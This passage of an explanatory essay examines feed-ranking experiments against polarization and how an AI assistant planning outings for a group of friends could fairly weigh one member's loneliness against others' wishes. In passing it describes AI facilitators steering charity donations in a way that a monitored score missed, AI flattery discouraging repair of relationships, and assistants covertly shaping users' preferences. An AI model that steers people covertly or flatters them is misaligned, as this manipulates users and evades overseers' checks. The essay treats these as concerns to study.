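During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta had tried several changes to Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on polarization. They switched some users to a newest-first feed, and for others removed reshared posts, political advertisements or some of the content from like-minded sources. These changes were much blunter than the one Piccardi and colleagues made. A newest-first feed stops favouring hostile posts but doesn't push them down, and cutting content from like-minded sources removes harmless posts, such as a friend's holiday photos, along with hostile ones.

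Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for the Meta results. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously been using the newest-first feed. Switching these users to the algorithm made their opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and current events, and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off for the other three quarters did not have a comparable effect in the opposite direction.

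The likely explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. A newest-first feed then still shows posts from those accounts. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off can miss this influence. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people who had left X's default setting were probably not typical users.

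This doesn't explain the lack of an effect on affective polarization, because Gauthier and colleagues found none in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than deeper political identities. What the algorithm changes also matters. QUT, an Australian university, reports that X's algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points. Such a change can shift opinions on policy without changing how much people like the other party.

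A platform that monitored only affective polarization would therefore have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. Similarly, the AI facilitators shifted money between charities without changing the consensus score, so monitoring only that score would have missed the shift. Stray and colleagues do not report effects on policy opinions, so their rankers could have changed those opinions without anyone noticing.

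### How much a small average means

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for an individual. If polarization scores follow a bell curve, about 51% of people with an altered feed would be less polarized than the median person with an ordinary feed, compared with 50% if altering the feed had no effect. The same average could come from everyone moving 1.5 points on the thermometer, or from one person in ten moving 15 points and the rest not moving.

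The rankers reduced the average gap between the parties by 1.5 points, which is less than 4% of the original 40. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a fall of this size would undo two and a half years of growth. That is correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is.

A better argument for taking the result seriously is that platforms already rank their users' feeds, so they can easily apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it in place indefinitely. According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, other attempts to reduce polarization lower the gap by an average of 5.4 points, but most of them are single sessions whose effects may not last. A platform also couldn't run such sessions for a hundred million people.

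The experiment offers some evidence that the effect lasts for months, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's length suggests. Of the 9,386 participants, 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates with and without an altered feed, which makes a biased comparison less likely. But the published estimate combines the surveys from before and after the election, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing or fading.

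It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond X. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X on desktop before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Adding back people who used X for up to five minutes a week restored it to 0.027, significant at the 5% level. The first result could mean that most of the benefit came from X, or just that the smaller sample was too noisy.

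### What a browser extension cannot show

The extension probably altered only a small part of what participants saw on social media. Just over half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on it, but the extension could not change feeds on their phones, and on desktop it left advertisements and posts without text in place. A platform that used the same ranker everywhere would alter much more of what people see, which might increase the effect.

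Everyone else on the platforms also kept their usual feeds. If a participant became less hostile and shared calmer posts, almost everyone who saw those posts would have been outside the experiment. The extension also gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently, because a few thousand readers don't matter enough to them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for both reasons.

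They may be right about the direction. But Milli and colleagues note that people learn to produce what a ranking rewards, and this would apply to a bridging classifier too. A campaign could learn to add a personal story and expressions of concern to an attack. The classifiers scored posts by people who did not know about them, and they might work less well once people did.

The participants are another limitation. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and fewer than 4% ended up in the study. All of them used Chrome on a computer, agreed to let researchers alter their feeds in exchange for payment, and lived in a country with two main parties. In a country with six parties, even the measure of polarization would need to change.

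### Simulated platforms

Researchers can change everyone's feed at once if the users are simulated. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The simulated users could post, repost, and follow one another. The researchers tested six changes, including a newest-first feed, more posts from the other party, and a ranking using the same family of bridging classifiers as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

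To measure how separate the parties were, they counted follows across party lines, $E$, and within them, $I$:

$$\text{E–I index} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The index is −1 if everyone follows only their own side and 0 if follows within and across parties are equal in number. It averaged −0.84 on the unaltered platform, meaning 8% of follows crossed party lines. With bridging classifiers it rose to −0.74, or 13%. This was the largest improvement of the six, but one of the five runs of the unaltered platform also reached −0.74, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

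The bridging ranking also substantially weakened the tendency for strong partisans to attract more followers and reposts, but it concentrated attention slightly more on a few users because the same high-scoring posts kept appearing. The newest-first feed spread attention far more evenly, so that the most popular user had about 56 followers instead of 203, but it strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Showing people more posts from the other party changed very little.

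Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may come from how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the new accounts then post more of the same. On this view, changing the ranking leaves the main cause in place. The mechanism is plausible, and it fits the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that people kept following accounts they had started to follow under X's algorithm.

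The simulation is weak evidence about real people, though. It measured who followed whom, not how users felt about the other party, and it could not represent users enjoying a feed or abandoning it. Language models may also exaggerate how partisans behave, since they learned about partisans from text. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models are hard to validate and call their findings a starting point. They made each change more extreme than a real platform could, so the modest gains are upper limits within the simulation.

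*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a more recent simulation that did include a comparison with people. Its 13,835 simulated users saw real posts from X along with extra verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news or having celebrities endorse it. The effect of adding news went in the same direction as in a similar study with human participants. This supports using simulations to choose which designs to test first. But engagement with news is a different outcome from polarization, and the people who received extra news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not become better informed.

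### Less polarized, with a slightly worse experience

Stray and colleagues measured the users' own experience, which the simulations leave out. They asked people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index combining the answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankers.

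The evidence that users' experience got worse is somewhat stronger than the evidence that polarization fell, because the two estimates have the same standard error and the change in experience is larger. Both changes are very small.

The table shows the change in experience for each ranker, in standard deviations, and the change in desktop use, in minutes per day.

| Ranker | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
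|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only Challenging Stereotypes and Add News made users' experience significantly worse. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their expectations. Both rankers also added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Challenging Stereotypes made room for them by removing other posts, some of which the user may have valued.

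The index doesn't directly measure whether people liked their feeds. Someone who says they saw content that is bad for the world is making a judgement about society, and may have enjoyed the rest of the feed. The combined score also doesn't show which answers changed. A designer would respond differently if people felt less connected to their friends than if they noticed more bad news.

Users' experience worsened by about 0.050 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.015 among everyone else, though the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Polarization fell by about the same amount in both groups. An average over all users would hide the apparent difference in experience.

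The collective gain doesn't always require a worse experience for users. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarization about as much as Add News did without significantly worsening the experience, although the data can't rule out a small decline. Challenging Stereotypes clearly worsened the experience and had no clear benefit. If later experiments confirm these differences, a platform could avoid much of the trade-off by choosing a better ranker, and would only have to decide whether the remaining trade-off is justified.

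Time spent on the platform did not follow the same pattern as polarization or experience. Stray and colleagues report that the rankers together reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.20, and increased use of X by 0.32, or about 19 seconds. These pooled figures are almost identical to those for the two classifier rankers combined, so they may not reflect all five. Weighting the five separate estimates by group size gives an average increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes. Still, four of the five rankers seem to have increased time on X, so making a feed less divisive need not reduce the time people spend on it.

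A company that chose between rankers by time spent on X would keep Challenging Stereotypes, which made people's experience worse, and reject Diverse Approval, which did not. A company that relied on users' reports would reject Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization. Those reports cover only the reader's own experience. If a reader becomes less hostile toward the other party, some of the benefit goes to neighbours or colleagues who support that party, and the reports would not measure it.

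## Who sets the target and what members may refuse

Any system that mediates between users will sometimes give one person less of what they want for the sake of others. A platform may do this, for example, when it makes its feeds less divisive. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what could give a system the right to do this.

Six friends share an assistant that plans their outings and sends the invitations. Their messages show that Nell is lonely and that Joel and Amira avoid her. The assistant estimates that if Nell came along more often, she would gain 6 points of happiness, Femi, Lucy and Hana would gain 1 each, and Joel and Amira would lose 2 each. It has no information about why Joel and Amira avoid her. Joel may just find Nell dull, and Amira may be afraid of her.

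### What could justify inviting Nell

An assistant that serves the friends' combined preferences would invite Nell, because the gains exceed the losses by 5 points. The best argument for this is that her loneliness counts as much as anyone else's discomfort. Leaving things as they are would also be a decision, and it would favour the people who already have company.

But Nell's claim then depends on how many people dislike her. If each of the five others lost 2 points, the total would fall by 4 and the assistant would help leave her out. The result also depends on which preferences the assistant adds up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes what people want for themselves from what they think is best all things considered. Joel might not enjoy an evening with Nell and still believe that the group ought to invite her.

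Joel and Amira could also be wrong about what is good for them. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticize developers for training AI on people's immediate reactions and ignoring effects that build up over months or years. They cite research suggesting that flattery from AI can make users less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. If the assistant keeps agreeing with Joel that Nell is tiresome, he may rate it highly but lose Nell as a friend. On this view, the assistant should serve people's welfare even when that conflicts with what they currently want.

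The assistant may also have partly shaped those wishes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that people's preferences change through interaction with an AI, although alignment research has usually treated them as stable and independent of it. Two years of outings without Nell could have made Joel indifferent to her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that schools and public health services deliberately shape what people want. They cite an experiment in which software agents encouraged selected pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and overall cooperation increased.

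But Amira could hardly prove such an assistant wrong. If she objects to seeing Nell, it can treat her objection as one of the short-sighted wishes it is supposed to disregard. If she later says she likes Nell, that may be because the assistant has influenced her. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the problem of paternalism and want developers to make explicit whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values. Concern for Amira's welfare can't justify steering her into dinner with Nell, because the assistant does so mainly for Nell's good. A teacher who makes a child practise reading, by contrast, overrules the child for the child's own good.

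Contractualists look for a rule that everyone could accept. In the best-known version, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that people may reject a principle only on their own behalf, and only for reasons that anyone in their position would have. They can't reject it because it lowers the group's total welfare, or just because a particular person is involved.

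Amira can reasonably reject a rule that lets the assistant secretly arrange for people to meet those they avoid, because anyone in her position would lose control over whom they see, and some would be in danger. Nell can reject a rule that forbids the assistant from doing anything for a member who is left out, because a suggestion to include her would burden the others little and could help her a great deal. Both might accept a rule that lets the assistant openly suggest inviting everyone, and lets any member privately refuse to be put together with someone, without giving a reason.

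*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different version, in which a contract must leave everyone better off than having no contract. Joel and Amira would reject a plan that leaves each of them 2 points worse off. If the assistant also moved the outings closer to their homes, and each of them gained 3 points from this, both would be 1 point better off overall and could agree. This version protects people who can walk away, but it offers little to someone like Nell, who has nothing to trade. Scanlon's version protects her better, though two careful people could disagree about what is reasonable.

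Levine and colleagues also consider when an AI should ask people what they would agree to and when it should work this out for itself. Asking is slower, so it is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than asking costs. They measure the outcome by the Nash product of people's gains, but a simple total shows the idea. Say there is a 10% chance that Amira is afraid of Nell, and that in that case the invitation would cost the group 30 points instead of gaining it 5. Inviting Nell without asking is then worth

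$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 30 = 1.5$$

points on average. Asking Amira first, and dropping the idea if she is afraid, is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The assistant should therefore ask unless the question itself would cost more than 3 points, for instance by revealing something that Nell had told it in confidence.

People who can't agree on what is reasonable may still agree on a fair way to decide. In the talk *A Matter of Principle*, based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that telling an AI to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved, and doesn't justify its conduct to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling want AI to follow principles that come from a fair process.

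In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) observes that whoever controls a system between people gains power over them, and that the system also changes how much power those people have over one another. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar thinks such power must be used for the right purpose, in the right way, and by the right people. By that standard, a company isn't entitled to run the friends' social life just because it would do it well. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that designing and managing these systems is a form of governing.

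The friends could vote on how the assistant should treat people who are left out. Voting before anyone has been left out would be kinder, because a vote now would be about Nell, with her present. But fair votes can have bad results. Four members could require Amira to have dinner with someone she fears, or five could decide to drop Nell.

Individual protections would rule out the first of these results. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people's rights limit what others may do to them for a greater overall good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a narrower case for vetoes. Copyright holders, for example, might be able to stop an AI from copying their work even if most users would enjoy the result. The friends' assistant might be forbidden to deceive a member, pass on a confidence, or bring two people together when one has refused. Within those limits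 it could suggest that Femi ask Nell to the cinema, or help Nell plan an evening of her own. Nell might get most of her 6 points this way, without making Joel or Amira worse off.

These protections don't determine how much help Nell should get, and if all five of the others refuse her company, she will still be alone. Existing law is little help here. In the discussion of *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, one reader proposed international human rights law as a limit on what an AI may do for whoever is in charge of it, but that law doesn't cover who comes to dinner. Another reader replied that the law is so weakly enforced that an AI that followed it rigidly might look like an alignment failure.

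Still, a private right to refuse has a practical advantage over adding up points or promoting welfare, because it gives the correct result whether Amira is bored or frightened, and the assistant will often not know which.

### Aligning to relationships and norms

All of these answers start from what individuals want, need or could accept. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield thinks this is a mistake. She argues in *Alignment is social* that human groups depend on shared judgements about which behaviour is acceptable, and that these judgements shape what members want in the first place. In hunter-gatherer groups, for instance, anyone in camp when there is food gets to eat, even if they did nothing to collect it. One person can specialize in fetching water and another in picking berries because both trust that rules like this will still hold next week.

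On this account, giving an AI a list of principles isn't enough, because people still have to decide how the principles apply. Courts decide what "due process" means in a constitution, and housemates have to talk about whether leaving the milk out was all right. Hadfield wants AI to have *normative competence*, the ability to work out what an unfamiliar group accepts, as a person could in a foreign country. In *Alignment is social*, an ICML abstract for the same talk, Hadfield also proposes training models to give justifications that stand up in debate, and having juries of people oversee what models do.

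Norms also depend on the kind of relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This might be sensible for a maths tutor but a serious fault in a mental health app. The paper distinguishes four functions that relationships can serve (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating), and different relationships combine them in different ways.

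This explains a difference in Nell's case that the points leave out, since Joel loses 2 points whether the six are colleagues or friends. If they were colleagues on a project, leaving Nell out of meetings would stop her from doing her job, and Joel's dislike would hardly count. Among friends, he may spend his evenings with whomever he likes. Earp and colleagues also note that the AI's provider is a third party to any relationship between a person and an AI. The company that provides the friends' assistant is therefore involved in the group too, and it may have its own reasons for wanting more outings.

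The first objection to relational alignment is that its target is vague. Nobody can look up a friendship group's norms, and an assistant that learns by watching may learn the wrong ones. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents that answered difficult exam questions in a group. The group had an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If a newcomer broke the rule, the others withheld their reasoning and replied "No response." Newcomers given only a record of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model.

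Newcomers did better with an extra component for working out or copying the group's norms, but they also picked up habits unrelated to the rule. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the group also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's description of the rule included all four. The better a model followed the real rule, the more irrelevant habits it copied, and this continued even when the researchers penalized the copying. Real groups have more familiar norms than "brimble", so an assistant might do better with them. But the friends' assistant could easily mistake a habit, such as always meeting on Fridays, for something the group cares about.

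Conformity is a more serious worry. Wynn and colleagues note that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance and exclusion, which is also how Joel and Amira treat Nell. An assistant that learned norms by watching whom the group punishes could conclude that Nell had broken one, and start avoiding her too. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) warns that too much conformity can lead groups to unjust outcomes. Hadfield can rightly reply that good institutions let people challenge a norm and give reasons against it, but the assistant then needs some standard for judging those reasons besides what the group currently accepts.

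An assistant may also hold people to norms they are outgrowing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose assistants pull them towards a record of their past values. At each step, the assistant changes its user's values $V$ by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(M - V)$$

where $M$ is the record and $\alpha$ the strength of the assistant's influence. The record also moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values. Imagine that Joel's feelings about Nell have improved from −2 to 0, but the record still stands at −2. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the assistant pulls him back to −0.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the record rises only to −1.8, so the next pull is also towards dislike. The simulation contains no data on real users, but it shows why an assistant should not treat last year's avoidance as a permanent fact.

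Finally, an assistant that aims at lasting relationships may keep people in bad ones. If a woman asks for help with a partner who controls her money, an assistant rewarded for keeping couples together would look for a compromise. If Amira avoids Nell because Nell kept turning up uninvited at her flat, bringing them together could harm her. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, require a mediator who learns of domestic abuse between the parties to take appropriate steps, including ending the mediation if necessary. A designer could follow the same principle by having the assistant value relationships for what they do for the people in them and treat a separation as a possible success.

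### Neutrality and impartiality

The assistant takes a position on Nell even if it tries to stay out of the matter. If it books Fridays because most of the group is free then, it leaves her out, since she works on Fridays. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems that structure interaction are "never neutral", because any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

Human mediators have the same difficulty, and their code sets a more achievable standard. The *Model Standards* define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. A mediator must disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from a case they can't handle impartially. The parties make the decisions and can leave, and the mediator may not undermine their choice in order to settle more cases. The mediator's fee should not depend on the result. These rules put informed choice ahead of quick agreement, which is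 a value judgement, but they are impartial because they don't favour either party.

Some AI mediators would have trouble meeting this standard. Known, for example, charges per date, so its fee depends on the result. A model rewarded in training only for reaching agreement has an incentive much like a settlement bonus.

Mediators disagree about how far their duties extend. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators in environmental disputes should take some responsibility for whether a settlement is fair, including to people who took no part in the negotiations. Joseph Stulberg replied that mediators who do this can no longer be neutral and give the parties reason not to trust them. His objection is strong when both sides are present and can look after themselves, but weaker for an assistant when Nell is already missing from the outings it plans.

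A developer can test an assistant's impartiality by swapping the names and checking whether it makes the same suggestions when Amira is the lonely one and Nell avoids her. The developer can repeat this thousands of times with invented groups. The test detects favouritism towards particular people or types of people, but it can't determine how much weight loneliness should have, since a rule can give loneliness any weight and still treat everyone alike.

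An assistant can be impartial without giving everyone the same. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Nell, Lucy and Hana all want the last concert ticket and Nell has missed the past four outings, the assistant could put her name in the hat twice and the others' once, but someone would first have to decide that four missed outings double a claim. With that weighting, Nell would have a 50% chance and the others 25% each.

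### Safeguards and what they cost

The friends could protect themselves by learning what the assistant is trying to do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, but such a notice gives weak protection if few people read it. A very specific notice could also be cruel. If the assistant announced that it had suggested Nell because she was lonely, it would embarrass her and spoil the invitation. It could instead state its general rule when the group first sets it up, and explain a particular suggestion only to someone who asks, without revealing what anyone told it in confidence.

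Requiring everyone's consent protects people better, but it quickly becomes impractical as a group grows. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a proposal, all six friends will agree 53% of the time, and a group of 20 only 12% of the time. The existing arrangement usually stays in place, which suits those who benefit from it. The group can reduce this problem by agreeing once on how the assistant works and asking for individual consent only on matters that affect someone directly, such as being introduced to a stranger. People who join later would also need to consent.

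A right to refuse lets Amira say no without persuading anybody. She could tell the assistant never to put her together with Nell, much as a member of a dating app could block all contact from AI agents. This mainly hurts Nell, who may get fewer invitations and never learn why. Or Nell may work it out, because in a group of six it is easy to notice who is always missing, so the assistant should not promise Amira that nobody will guess.

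The option to leave gives members limited protection. If the group makes all its plans through the assistant, anyone who stops using it may also lose touch with their friends. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, a group can also become less able to improve, because the people who care most about a problem may leave instead of complaining. A developer can make refusal easier by letting people receive invitations by ordinary text message, but it then loses some control over the service and some of its data.

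Appeals are for people who think the system has treated them wrongly. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms complain about moderation decisions, first to the company and then to an independent dispute body. Hadfield's juries could hear cases where the rule itself is unclear. Both processes take people's time, and an appeal can conflict with somebody else's privacy. If Nell asks why the assistant never suggests her for dinner, an honest and complete answer would reveal Amira's refusal. A reviewer could see that refusal and check that the assistant acted properly, but could tell Nell only that it had followed the rules.

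An outside auditor can compare many groups, which is how the steering in the charity experiments was found, and can check whether the stated objective matches the one the company trains for. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms every year. But auditors need data, and for an assistant among friends the data are private conversations. Auditors can avoid some of the intrusion by testing the system on invented groups, but they may miss how it behaves with real ones. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

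### Letting members choose the rule

Members of some online services already choose the rules that shape what they see. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has let users choose among feeds built by other users. Since 2024, it has also let them subscribe to independent moderation services, which label posts so that each subscriber can hide them or see a warning. People with unusual tastes can have a feed that suits them without having to win a vote.

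This works well when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. It works less well when much of the benefit goes to others, because readers might reasonably pick the feed they enjoy most, even when everyone would be better off if they all picked a calmer one. It can't solve the friends' problem either, because Joel can't choose an outing without Nell while Lucy chooses the same outing with her.

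Making a choice together requires some form of self-government. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write and enforce rules for each community, so a science forum can delete jokes that would be welcome elsewhere. Members can suggest changes or start a rival community, but they usually can't vote the moderators out. English Wikipedia gives its contributors more control. They work out most of its policies through open discussion, and experienced editors elect an Arbitration Committee to rule on serious disputes about conduct. This system takes a great deal of unpaid work, and newcomers find its rules hard to learn.

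The company that owns a service can limit what its members decide or refuse. In 2023 thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest at new charges for outside apps. Reddit kept the charges and told moderators that it could replace those who refused to reopen. In 2012 Facebook held a vote on policy changes that included abolishing such votes. About 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the changes. But the result would have been binding only if 30% of users, about 300 million people, had voted, and Facebook made the changes.

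People can also help write the principles for an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones the company had written itself, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The exercise showed that a developer can train a model on principles chosen by such a vote, but participants could not require Anthropic to use the result in its products.

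Six friends need a much simpler process. Their assistant could offer a few rules to choose from when they set it up, such as inviting everyone by default, letting whoever organizes an outing decide, or taking turns to choose the guests. A majority could change the rule later but could not remove Amira's right to refuse. The friends would still have to spend an evening discussing the choice, and the most talkative members would probably have the most influence. Nell would at least take part in choosing the rule, and could ask for a different one without having to say she was lonely.
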